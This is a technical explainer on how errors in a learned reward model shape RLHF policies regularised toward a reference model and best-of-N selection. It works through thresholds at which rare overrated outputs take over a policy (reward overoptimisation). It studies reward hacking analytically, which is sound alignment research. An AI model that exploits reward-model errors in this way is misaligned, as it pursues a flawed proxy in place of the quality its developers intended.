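# How errors in a learned reward affect the top-scored outputs of a policy regularised toward a reference model

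## Preference scores, reference policies and how they combine

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. Researchers call such a model a policy and each reply an output. Developers normally start from a model already fine-tuned on example answers. They collect human judgements of its outputs, fit a second model (the reward model) that gives any output a number, called the learned score, and then train the first model to produce outputs with high scores. Because the learned score is an estimate and can be wrong, training also penalises the model for drifting away from the starting model, which is called the reference policy.

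Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a given style and summarise articles. They used the penalty partly to keep the text coherent and partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid. How well the penalty keeps the policy in that range depends on how the score and the reference combine.

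### From comparisons to scores

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons, because people are bad at giving absolute scores. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for a number, so they asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations instead. In OpenAI's later work on instruction-following, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

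The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such pairs into scores. It gives each output a score s and assumes that the chance of a person preferring output a to output b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b))))

If two answers have a reward gap of 0, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so if people choose a over b nine times in ten, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The training loss for each pair is −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

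In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their disagreement is useful information, because a pair of outputs that splits the labellers has a small gap in score. This interpretation rests on strong assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and it makes no difference who does the judging. The same guide notes that real data often violate these assumptions. Any reference to a true score presupposes them. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no true score exists, so the error in the learned score is undefined.

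Even when the assumptions hold, comparisons fix only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gives two such answers scores of 2 and 1, adding 100 to both leaves the gap at 1, so the predicted preference and the loss stay the same. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. So if an answer to one prompt scores 4 and an answer to a different prompt scores 1, we can't tell from the scores which answer is better.

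Developers pick the zero point of the scores by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shifts the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations average 0. Ziegler and colleagues gave the reference policy's outputs an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. Setting the variance, unlike shifting the average, changes the gaps between scores. Halving every score has the same effect on the optimised policy as doubling the strength of the penalty, so a penalty strength copied from one project to another means little unless the scores are on the same scale.

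Score error is the learned score minus the true score, which makes sense only if both scores have the same zero point, and that zero point is free to choose. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, subtracts from each score the average score of the reference policy's outputs for that prompt, and proves that this does not change the predicted preferences, the optimised policy or the top-scored output. A reward model that rates every answer to a prompt 5 points too high therefore has no error for any purpose here.

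Errors in a learned reward arise because the comparison data do not determine the score of every possible reply. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that, for a fixed, finite set of items, the data determine the scores (up to an additive constant) if the comparisons are strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. An item that wins every comparison breaks this condition, and its best-fitting score is infinite. In language-model data, hardly any answer appears twice, and one network has to score every prompt and reply. For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) concludes that the classical theory does not carry over directly. The network scores new texts by their resemblance to those people compared, so its scores for very different texts are extrapolations.

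### The penalised objective and its solution

Write ref(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives to output y, and π(y) for the probability under the policy in training. The standard objective, for one prompt, is to maximise

J(π) = (average of s(y) over outputs drawn from π) − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/ref(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to outputs that the reference makes unlikely. The penalty strength β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so a smaller β means harder optimisation of the reward. (Some papers write 1/η or 1/γ for β.) Swapping the two policies gives a different divergence. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) covers both the "reverse" form defined above and the "forward" form, which averages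 over the reference's outputs instead. The reverse form is the usual one, and "KL divergence" means that form from here on.

The objective has an exact solution. Take the policy

π\*(y) = ref(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/ref(y)) + β ln Z. Put that in place of s(y) in the objective, and the reference cancels:

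J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this short argument, and Zhao derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier. π\* is the reweighted policy, obtained by multiplying each reference probability by exp(score/β) and then normalising.

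Comparing two outputs removes Z as well:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = (ref(a) / ref(b)) × exp((s(a) − s(b))/β)

The policy depends on the scores only through their differences, so adding the same constant to every answer's score doesn't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as a lemma, and rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to train on preferences without a separate reward model.

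Nobody can compute Z for a language model, since it sums over every possible reply, so developers use reinforcement learning to approximate π\*. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close this gets, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the score. They drew many continuations from the reference, weighted each by exp(score/β) to estimate the score π\* would get, and compared that with the scores of their trained policies. After two million training continuations a significant gap remained, though longer training largely closed it. At large divergences, the estimate needed more samples than they could feasibly draw. The formula is best read as describing the policy that training moves toward, and a run that stops early will fall short of it.

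### Three outputs, worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. A is a short, adequate answer that the reference policy usually gives. B is a fuller and better one. C is an unusual answer of middling quality with features that the reward model overrates. A is the zero point for both the true reward and the learned reward.

| Output | Reference probability | True score | Learned score |
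|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2 |

With β = 1, the weights are 0.70 × exp(0) = 0.70 for A, 0.29 × exp(1) = 0.788 for B and 0.01 × exp(2) = 0.074 for C. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.562, gives 44.8%, 50.5% and 4.7%. The same calculation with smaller values of β gives the other rows.

| β | A | B | C | KL divergence (nats) | Average learned score | Average true score |
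|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 44.8% | 50.5% | 4.7% | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 20.7% | 63.2% | 16.1% | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 34.2% | 64.3% | 2.68 | 1.63 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 4.59 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

At moderate values of β, the reweighted policy mostly shifts probability from A to B, as intended. C becomes more probable than B only when β drops below about 0.30. The average learned score keeps rising down the table, while the average true score peaks and then falls. Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation.

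### Best-of-N

Best-of-N, the other common way to optimise a score, requires no further training of the policy. It draws N outputs from the reference policy, scores each of them, and returns the one with the highest learned score. A larger N optimises the score harder but takes more compute for every answer, since the model has to generate N outputs to return one.

In the example, best-of-N returns C whenever C is among the N draws, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. This is 3.9% for N = 4 and 63% for N = 100. If C is not drawn, best-of-N returns B unless all N draws are A. Using N = 100 therefore gives roughly the same result as β = 0.25.

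Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the reweighted policy also depends on how far apart they are. If the reward model gave C a score of 20 instead of 2, best-of-N would return C exactly as often as before, but the reweighted policy would produce C almost every time, even at β = 1. A very inflated score on one rare output can therefore distort a policy trained with a KL penalty far more than it can distort best-of-N with a modest N.

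### Zero probability and very small probability

The support of a policy is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Neither best-of-N nor the reweighted policy can produce an output outside the reference's support, because best-of-N only selects among samples from the reference, and reweighting multiplies the reference's probabilities, so a zero stays zero. The KL divergence enforces the same limit on every other policy, because it becomes infinite as soon as π gives any probability to an output outside that support. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that, for tasks where an answer either passes or fails, if the reference gives passing answers zero probability, then so does every policy at finite divergence, and the optimal policy is the reference itself.

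A language model computes the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with a softmax, which exponentiates a raw score for every token in the vocabulary and normalises the results. An exponential is never zero, so every token string has some probability, even gibberish. These probabilities are tiny even for good text. A 200-token reply whose tokens each had a probability of one half has a probability of about 10^−60, so the ratio between two outputs' probabilities is more informative than either probability alone. Kang gives a limit on how much reweighting can raise an output's probability. If all scores lie between −B and B, the probability can grow by a factor of at most exp(2B/β), which is about 3,000 with B = 1 and β = 0.25, and nearly 500 million with B = 1 and β = 0.1. A strong enough optimiser can reach rare outputs within the support.

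Some common sampling settings give certain strings a probability of exactly zero. At each step, top-k sampling keeps the k most probable next tokens and discards the rest. Top-p sampling instead keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either method rules out any string that contains a discarded token. Changing the sampling temperature does not remove any tokens. The temperature of 0.7 that Ziegler and colleagues used for their story tasks only makes likely tokens more likely.

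This makes it important to know which distribution serves as the reference. Best-of-N with top-p sampling chooses only among outputs drawn from a truncated distribution. But if a training run computes its KL penalty from the full softmax probabilities, every string stays available to the policy, even where the labellers judged only samples from a truncated sampler. The reward model then scores kinds of text that no labeller could have seen, and the policy can move toward them.

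### Three orderings

A policy's "top outputs" can refer to at least three different rankings. In the example, the true score ranks the outputs B, C, A, and the learned score ranks them C, B, A. The reweighted policy at β = 1 ranks them B, A, C by probability, which depends on both the learned score and the reference probability. The policy's ranking approaches the reference's at large β and the learned score's at small β.

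Getting the top of the learned ranking right is easier than getting the whole policy right. Kang proves that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from choosing the top-scored output shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, while earlier bounds for the full reweighted policy shrink only in proportion to one over that number. In a simulation, an exponential curve fitted the fall in error better than an inverse one. But the conditions are demanding, since the best output must lead every other output in the support by a fixed margin. The simulation also had only six outputs, all equally likely under the reference. A language model's support contains vastly more strings, many of them nearly equal in quality and most of them unlike anything a labeller has compared. The top-scored string could well be one that the reference would almost never produce.

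An output's rank under the learned score does not determine how much harm an error in that score will do. The reward model scores C 1.5 above its correct score of 0.5, which raises C's probability from 1.1% to 4.7% at β = 1 and from 0.4% to 64% at β = 0.25. Adding the same 1.5 to the scores of all three outputs would not have changed their probabilities at either setting. Anyone deciding whether to optimise a learned score therefore needs the reference probabilities and β, as well as the size of the errors, to work out which errors change what the policy produces.

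## Calculate which size of error matters for which output

The reweighted policy has an exact formula, so anyone who knows an output's reference probability, the error in its score and β can calculate how much that error changes the policy. Many large errors are harmless, and some small ones are serious. Changing β can reverse which of two errors matters more, because an error that has almost no effect under a strong penalty can give its output most of the probability under a weak one.

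### How an error changes the odds

Under the reweighted policy, the odds of output a over output b are the reference odds multiplied by exp((s(a) − s(b))/β). If each learned score s is the true score plus an error e, these odds equal the odds that an accurate reward model would have produced, multiplied by exp((e(a) − e(b))/β).

If only output a has an error e in its learned reward, its odds against every other output are multiplied by exp(e/β). At β = 0.2, an error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 12, an error of 1 by 148 and an error of 2 by about 22,000. Halving β squares each of these factors. If a and b have the same error, the odds between them don't change. Only differences between errors affect the policy, so underrating the good outputs by 0.5 has the same effect as overrating everything else by 0.5.

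When an output's reference probability is zero, the multiplier leaves it at zero, so no finite error can matter. The multiplier scales any nonzero reference probability, however small.

The formula also works for groups of outputs, and in practice it usually needs to be applied to groups. A single long reply is so improbable that an error on it alone would have to be enormous to matter. But reward models tend to overrate features such as length or flattery, which thousands of different replies can share, so the relevant number is the group's combined probability. If the members have different errors, the group's odds are multiplied by the average of exp(e/β) across its members, and the largest errors dominate that average. Suppose that all members have the same true score, and that 1% of the group's probability has an error of 2 while the rest has none. The average error is only 0.02, but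 at β = 0.2 the average multiplier is 221, the same as if every member had an error of 1.08.

### The score at which a rare group takes over

Suppose the replies to a prompt fall into three groups. Ordinary replies have 99% of the reference probability and a true score of 0. Good replies have 1% and a true score of 1. Flawed replies turn up once in a million samples and have a true score of 0. The reward model scores the first two groups correctly but overrates the flawed replies.

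A group's weight is its reference probability times exp(score/β), and its share of the policy is its weight divided by the total. A group with reference probability p and learned score s therefore has half of the policy when p × exp(s/β) equals W, the combined weight of everything else. Solving for s gives the threshold:

s = β × ln(W/p)

At β = 0.2, the ordinary replies have a total weight of 0.99 and the good ones 0.01 × exp(5) = 1.484, so W is 2.474. Dividing W by p, which is one millionth, gives 2.474 million. The natural logarithm of that is 14.72, and multiplying it by 0.2 gives a threshold of 2.94. At β = 0.05, the good replies have a total weight of 0.01 × exp(20), or about 4.85 million, and the weight of the ordinary ones is negligible. W/p is then about 4.85 trillion, its logarithm is 29.21, and the threshold is 0.05 × 29.21 = 1.46.

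| β | Share of good replies if all scores are accurate | Learned score that gives flawed replies 1% | Learned score that gives flawed replies 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 9.24 | 13.83 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 4.64 | 6.94 |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 2.03 | 2.94 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1.46 | 1.92 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 1.23 | 1.46 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 1.05 | 1.09 |

At β = 1 the policy is safe from almost any error on the flawed replies, but it's nearly useless, since good replies rise only from 1% to 2.7%. They become the majority only when β falls below about 0.22. At β = 0.1 they already make up nearly all replies, so reducing β further only lowers the error threshold.

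Once the good replies outweigh the ordinary ones, the threshold is very close to 1 + β × ln(0.01/0.000001), or 1 + 9.21β. The 1 is the score of the good replies, and the 9.21β is the extra score the flawed replies need because they are 10,000 times rarer than the good ones. As β tends to 0, the extra term vanishes and the threshold tends to 1.

The threshold rises only with the logarithm of how rare the flawed replies are. Making them ten times rarer raises it by 2.3β, which is 0.46 at β = 0.2 and 0.12 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.05, flawed replies that appear once in a billion samples from the reference model would still make up half of the policy's output if their learned score were 1.81.

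The Bradley–Terry model converts these thresholds into predicted preferences, which are easier to judge. Under the true scores, people would prefer a flawed reply to a good one 27% of the time. For flawed replies to make up half of the policy's outputs at β = 0.2, the reward model would have to predict that people prefer them 87% of the time. At β = 0.05, it would only have to predict 61%. A reward model that is badly wrong about an unfamiliar kind of text could plausibly make either mistake, but predicting 61% requires a much smaller error.

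The share of flawed replies also rises abruptly near the threshold, so a test that changes the scores only slightly would wrongly suggest that these replies could never matter. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the sensitivity of an output's probability π to its own score as π(1 − π)/β. With accurate scores at β = 0.2, the flawed replies have a share of 0.0000004, which initially rises by only 0.000002 per point of score. Extrapolating that rate to an error of 2.94 predicts a share of about 0.000006, but the actual share is one half. The rate at that point is 1.25 per point, and at the β = 0.05 threshold it is 5 per point.

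The same example shows why the size of an error is a poor guide by itself. Compare underrating the good replies by 0.5 with overrating the flawed ones by 2:

| Error | Average true score at β = 0.2 | Average true score at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Good replies underrated by 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.996 |
| Flawed replies overrated by 2 | 0.59 | 0.00002 |

At β = 0.2, the smaller error removes most of the improvement because it affects replies that would otherwise have become the majority, while the larger error gives the flawed replies a share of just 0.9%. At β = 0.05, the underrated replies still easily form the majority despite the smaller error, but the larger error makes almost all replies flawed. A developer who fixed the reward model's most harmful errors at one setting might therefore have fixed the wrong ones for the other.

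### The same limit as a divergence budget

Some developers limit the KL divergence instead of fixing β, or simply watch the divergence as training proceeds. For them, the useful question is how much divergence it takes to move a given share of the policy onto a rare group. If the group has probability p under the reference and q under the new policy, the divergence is at least

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

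This is the KL divergence between two coin flips. The minimum occurs when the new policy raises or lowers the probability of each group as a whole, without changing the relative probabilities inside it.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the formula to study commercial models that advise organisations. He treats the vendor's training as a limit on how far prompts can move a model from its default recommendation, and asks how large that limit must be for the model to stop favouring the default. Reaching an even split takes 0.51 nats if the model gives the default 90% of the time, 1.61 nats at 99%, and 2.76 nats at 99.9%. Park concludes that strong defaults are practically irreversible when the limit is small.

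For the flawed replies, p is one in a million and q is one half, so the formula gives 0.5 × ln(500,000) + 0.5 × ln(0.5) = 6.56 − 0.35 ≈ 6.2 nats. For any small p, moving half of the probability to the flawed replies takes a KL divergence of about ½ ln(1/(4p)), so making them ten times rarer adds only 1.15 nats. Over a 200-token reply, 6.2 nats averages 0.03 nats per token.

The reweighted policies at the two thresholds have larger divergences, 7.3 nats at β = 0.2 and 8.5 at β = 0.05, because they also move probability from ordinary to good replies. So flawed replies can't reach half of the probability at a divergence below 6.2 nats, but a measured divergence above that doesn't mean they have.

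A KL limit below 6.2 nats rules out an even split, but the policy can still produce many flawed outputs. A policy within 3 nats of the reference can put about 26% of its probability on the one-in-a-million group, and a policy within 1 nat can put 9.5% there. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so multiplying a tiny probability by 100,000 adds fairly little to the divergence, though it adds more to other penalties.

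In best-of-N sampling, a flawed reply wins if it is drawn and its learned score is above 1, which matches the threshold as β tends to 0. An even chance of drawing such a reply takes about 693,000 draws. Training by gradient steps may also fail to sample such replies and so stop short of the reweighted policy, but the formula is no basis for relying on that.

### When every error is small

The calculations so far assume that only one group of outputs has scoring errors. If instead any score can be wrong, but by no more than ε, the exact formula limits how much the errors can affect any output.

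For any output, its probability under the policy from the learned score, divided by its probability under the policy from the true score, is exp(e/β) times the ratio of the two normalising constants. The first factor lies between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β). The second has the same limits, because each term in the sum for the normalising constant changes by a factor within that range. The error can therefore raise or lower an output's probability by a factor of at most exp(2ε/β). Kang's limit on how far the policy can move from the reference is the special case where the true score is 0 for every output, so the learned score is all error.

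The factor of 2 is necessary because, in the worst case, one rare group is overrated by ε and everything else is underrated by ε, which is equivalent to an error of 2ε on the rare group alone. In the three-group example, the flawed replies can receive half of the policy's probability once ε reaches 1.47 at β = 0.2, or 0.73 at β = 0.05. If ε is below 0.5, a flawed reply cannot score above a good one, and the flawed group stays at least 10,000 times less probable than the good group at every β.

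The bound depends on ε only through the ratio ε/β. With errors of up to 0.1, an output's probability can change by a factor of up to 2.7 at β = 0.2 and up to 55 at β = 0.05. The log-odds of any group of outputs against all the others can change by at most 2ε/β, and a probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in its log-odds, so the group's share of the total probability can change by at most ε/(2β). With ε = 0.05, that is 12.5 percentage points at β = 0.2 and 50 at β = 0.05. If true scores range over one point, the average true score can fall by at most ε/(2β) points.

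*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines what happens to this guarantee as β goes to zero by studying how the best policy depends on the reward. Without a penalty, when several actions are equally good, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the policy jump from one to another. Xu proves that a bonus for randomness restores continuity but makes the policy less decisive. That bonus differs from a KL penalty toward a reference, but the odds formula gives similar behaviour for the penalty. If flawed and good replies tie at a learned score of 1, the flawed ones stay 10,000 times rarer no matter how small β is. If the flawed replies lead by 0.01, they become as common as the good ones at β = 0.0011 and take over completely as β falls further towards zero.

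*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also bounds the loss in the penalised objective, which is the average true score minus β times the divergence. The loss is at most a sum over all outputs. Each output contributes its true score minus its learned score, multiplied by its probability under the true-score policy minus its probability under the learned-score policy. An output therefore adds to the bound only if its score is wrong and its probability changes. When no error exceeds ε, the changes in probability add up to at most ε/β, so the loss is at most ε²/β. Halving every error cuts this limit to a quarter. For the flawed replies at the β = 0.2 threshold, the sum is 2.94 × 0.5 = 1.47, and the actual loss is 1.33. Most of that loss comes from the divergence penalty, since the average true score falls only from 0.60 to 0.30.

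Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, reach the number exp(2ε/β) by another route and for another purpose. They want to use existing, imperfect reward models to reduce the amount of new human feedback that training requires. A policy built from an imperfect score can collect useful data only if it still produces the outputs that the ideal policy would produce. Their measure of this is a coverage coefficient, the average over the ideal policy's outputs of their ideal probability divided by their probability under the imperfect policy. It is 1 when the two policies agree. For one prompt, they prove that

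coverage coefficient ≤ (average of exp(|e(y) − b|/β) over the ideal policy's outputs)²

for any constant b, which is free to choose because a shared error cancels. If no error exceeds ε, setting b to 0 gives exp(2ε/β).

When a few errors are much larger than the rest, the two bounds differ greatly. In the example of flawed replies at the β = 0.2 threshold, the range of the errors alone would allow a probability to change by a factor of up to 2.5 million, and the flawed replies' probability rises by a factor of about 1.2 million. But the ideal policy almost never produces these replies, so the average in the bound of Huang and colleagues is only 2, and its square is 4. The true coefficient is 2, since every ordinary and good reply has half the probability it has under the ideal policy.

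A coverage coefficient of 2 is reassuring for collecting data, but half of this policy's outputs are still flawed. The coefficient mainly detects good outputs that the learned score has pushed down. For instance, scoring the good replies 0 instead of 1 at β = 0.05 raises it to 100. It is little help in detecting bad outputs that the learned score has pushed up, which are the more pressing concern for anyone about to deploy the policy.

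Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on the same coefficient in terms of the loss in the penalised objective. This bound multiplies the loss by roughly exp(2R/β)/β when scores range from 0 to R, which gives about 40 trillion in this example. They say the bound based on score errors may be tighter in some cases, and here it is tighter by 13 orders of magnitude.

All of this assumes that someone knows ε, the maximum error over every possible reply, which is very hard to establish. The flawed replies' error of 2.94 adds less than 0.00001 to the average squared error on samples from the reference, and 10,000 such samples would have only a 1% chance of including a flawed reply.

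### What the support limit leaves open

No finite error matters for an output with zero probability under the reference model, but nearly all errors are on outputs with nonzero probability, where the reference's support gives no protection. Full softmax sampling excludes no strings, and truncated sampling excludes strings that contain an improbable token, whether or not the reward model overrates them. The same threshold as before determines which errors matter for the remaining strings.

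The barrier also keeps out good replies that the reference never produces, however high their true scores. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) proves this for correct lines of reasoning.

With full softmax sampling, the more common obstacle is that a good output is possible but extremely rare. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) studied models trained with rewards from automatic correctness checks. They sampled up to thousands of answers to each question, before and after training, and recorded whether at least one was right. On a set of hard graph-colouring problems, the ProRL model answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, against 12% for the model it started from. Given 2,048 attempts, both reached 100%. The original model could already produce correct answers, and training made them far more likely.

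Across all the tasks tested, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, and failed on 175 that the original had solved. The 48 gains don't contradict the support limit. A model with a one-in-10,000 chance of answering a question correctly would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts only about 10% of the time, so correct answers can be in the original model's support even if none were observed. The formula has more trouble explaining the 175 losses. If the check is accurate, exact reweighting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) and can never lower them. Sampling chance could account for some of the losses, and the rest presumably arise because training only approximates the reweighted policy. ProRL also resets the reference during training, so the results are weaker evidence about what a single fixed reference allows.

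Using more than one reference changes the threshold but doesn't make it better at separating good replies from bad ones. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* shows that penalising divergence from several references at once is equivalent to using one combined reference, a normalised geometric average of their probabilities. If any reference gives a reply zero probability, the combined reference does too, and the policy can't produce that reply. Smaller differences between references matter less. Suppose two equally weighted references agree about ordinary and good replies, but one produces flawed replies once in a million samples and the other once in a trillion. The combined reference produces them about once in a billion, which raises the threshold at β = 0.05 from 1.46 with the first reference alone to 1.81. An excellent reply with the same probabilities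 under the two references becomes harder to reach by the same amount.

The penalty limits excellent rare replies as much as overrated ones. Suppose the one-in-a-million group were excellent replies with a true score of 2, and the reward model scored them correctly. At β = 0.2 they would get 0.9% of the policy's probability, the same share as flawed replies wrongly scored at 2. Lowering β would raise the share of the excellent replies, along with that of any flawed ones with similar learned scores. Changing the reference is more selective. If developers added enough excellent replies to the fine-tuning examples to raise their reference probability to 1%, those replies would get about 99% of the policy's probability at the same β.

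## Why errors among the highest scores cost most

The thresholds worked out so far apply to one group of outputs at a time. A reward model usually makes mistakes all over its range, so a developer also needs to know which part of the ranking has to be right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that it is the top. Their theorem compares reward models that make different mistakes but move the policy equally far from the reference. Its formula supports their claim only in part. Confusing excellent outputs with very good ones loses fairly little, while ranking bad outputs at the top can lose almost everything.

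### Shuffled scores

Zhang and colleagues assume that true scores run from 0 to 1 and are uniform under the reference policy, so 10% of its outputs score above 0.9 and 1% score above 0.99. An output's true score is therefore its win rate against the reference. For example, an output that scores 0.8 beats 80% of the reference's outputs. The reference's average score is 0.5. The reward model assigns the same set of scores, but possibly to the wrong outputs, so learned scores are also uniform and each true score corresponds to exactly one learned score.

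With uniform scores, the reweighted policy multiplies the reference probability of an output with learned score u by

w(u) = exp(u/β) / (β × (exp(1/β) − 1))

The true score doesn't appear in this formula. The KL divergence is the policy's average of ln w(u), so it is the same for every shuffle:

KL = 1/(β × (1 − exp(−1/β))) − 1 − ln(β × (exp(1/β) − 1))

For β of 0.1 or less, this is almost exactly ln(1/β) − 1.

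True quality does depend on the shuffle. If outputs with learned score u have true score t(u), the policy's average true score is the average of t(u) weighted by w(u). Its average learned score is the average of u with the same weights, which no shuffle can change. Compared with an accurate reward model at the same β, a misranking therefore lowers the policy's average true score by the weighted average of u − t(u), which is the average score error on the optimised policy's outputs.

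As β falls, the policy's outputs come increasingly from the top of the learned ranking. The top-scored tenth receives 15% of the policy's probability at β = 1, 40% at β = 0.2 and 63% at β = 0.1. The bottom tenth receives 6% at β = 1 and less than 0.01% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, reversing the order of the outputs within the bottom tenth lowers the expected true reward by about a millionth of a point. The same error within the top tenth lowers it by about 0.01, which is exp(9), or roughly 8,100, times as much.

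Best-of-N concentrates on the top scores in much the same way. The highest of N learned scores falls in the top tenth with probability 1 − 0.9^N, which is 65% for N = 10. For N = 100, it falls in the top 1% with probability 63%, the same as for the reweighted policy at β = 0.01. Under these assumptions, best-of-N with N = 1/β gives similar results to the reweighted policy.

### Excellent, very good and bad

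Zhang and colleagues calculate the results of an accurate ranking, a fully reversed one, and rankings that reverse only the best or only the worst c% of outputs. Of these, only full reversal puts a bad output near the top, and it gets everything else wrong too. The same formula covers a smaller mistake of that kind, in which the worst 1% and the best 1% of outputs exchange scores. An output with a true score of 0.005 then gets a learned score of 0.995, and the other way round.

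| β | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the top-scored tenth | True score, accurate ranking | True score, best tenth reversed | True score, best and worst 1% exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 15% | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.572 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 63% | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.806 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | over 99.9% | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.364 |
| 0.001 | 5.91 | over 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.901 | 0.009 |

Reversing the best tenth lowers the policy's mean true score, compared with an accurate reward, by 0.01 at β = 0.1 and by 0.08 at β = 0.01. As β tends to 0, the policy concentrates on the output with the highest learned score, whose true score is 0.9. This is still overoptimisation, because the mean true score peaks at about 0.925 near β = 0.04 and then falls slightly as β decreases further. The loss from the reversal can never exceed 0.1, because no output's learned score is more than 0.1 above its true score.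 Similarly, misranking outputs within any band of the ranking can't lower the mean true score by more than the width of the band, however hard the developer optimises.

The exchange involves a fifth as many outputs, and at β = 1 it lowers the policy's average true score by only 0.01. The loss grows to 0.09 at β = 0.1 and 0.63 at β = 0.01, which leaves the policy worse than the reference it started from. The loss equals 0.99 times the difference between the shares of the policy's outputs that fall in the top-scored and bottom-scored 1%, and the top share rises from 1.6% to 9.5% to 63% as β falls. If β is small enough, the policy ends up producing outputs whose true score is about 0.01.

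Zhang and colleagues describe the central problem as failing to tell excellent responses from great ones, and say that the win rate collapses when the reward model is wrong about the best outputs. But their own error pattern, which reverses the order of the best c% of outputs, leaves a true score of at least 1 − c/100 in the limit, so the win rate collapses only when c is large. A reward model that can't order the best outputs limits how much optimisation can gain. It is much worse for a reward model to give some bad outputs its highest scores, because the policy may end up producing little else.

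### Is a correct top enough?

Zhang and colleagues claim that a reward model needs to order only a top fraction of outputs correctly. They report that the win rate quickly approaches the optimum at moderate KL divergence when the best 10% of outputs are in the right order, and is already close to optimal when the best 40% are.

The formula supports this, although ordering only the top 10% correctly is nearly sufficient only when β is small. Suppose the reward model reverses everything below the correctly ordered portion, which is the worst it can do. At β = 0.1, the average true score is 0.64 with the top 10% right and 0.89 with the top 40% right, compared with 0.90 for a perfect ranking. At β = 0.02, where the divergence is 2.9 nats, getting the top 10% right gives 0.974, compared with 0.980 for a perfect ranking.

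But these results depend on the assumption that the reward model only shuffles scores. If the best 40% of outputs hold the top 40% of learned scores, no high scores are left for bad outputs, which rules out the most harmful mistake. Suppose instead that the reward model puts the better 99% of outputs in perfect order but places the worst 1% above them all. At β = 0.01, the policy's average true score is then 0.37.

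The one-to-one map also gives outputs of equal quality equal learned scores. A real reward model might score two equally good answers differently because one is longer or more flattering. The outputs that share a high learned score are then a mixture of good and bad, and the policy's performance depends on the average true score of that mixture.

Assuming uniform scores is mostly harmless for the true score, since a developer can replace each true score by the percentage of reference outputs it beats. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption partly by this match between score and win rate. For the learned score it is a real restriction, because the policy responds to the gaps between scores. With uniform scores, reweighting can multiply a group's probability by at most about 1/β. At β = 0.1, flawed replies that make up one in a million reference outputs could make up at most about one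 in 100,000 of the policy's outputs. The previous section's flawed replies made up half of the policy's outputs at β = 0.2 because their learned score was far above the rest, which a shuffle of uniform scores doesn't allow. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, a policy can earn a very high learned score with almost no divergence from the reference model and no gain in true score.

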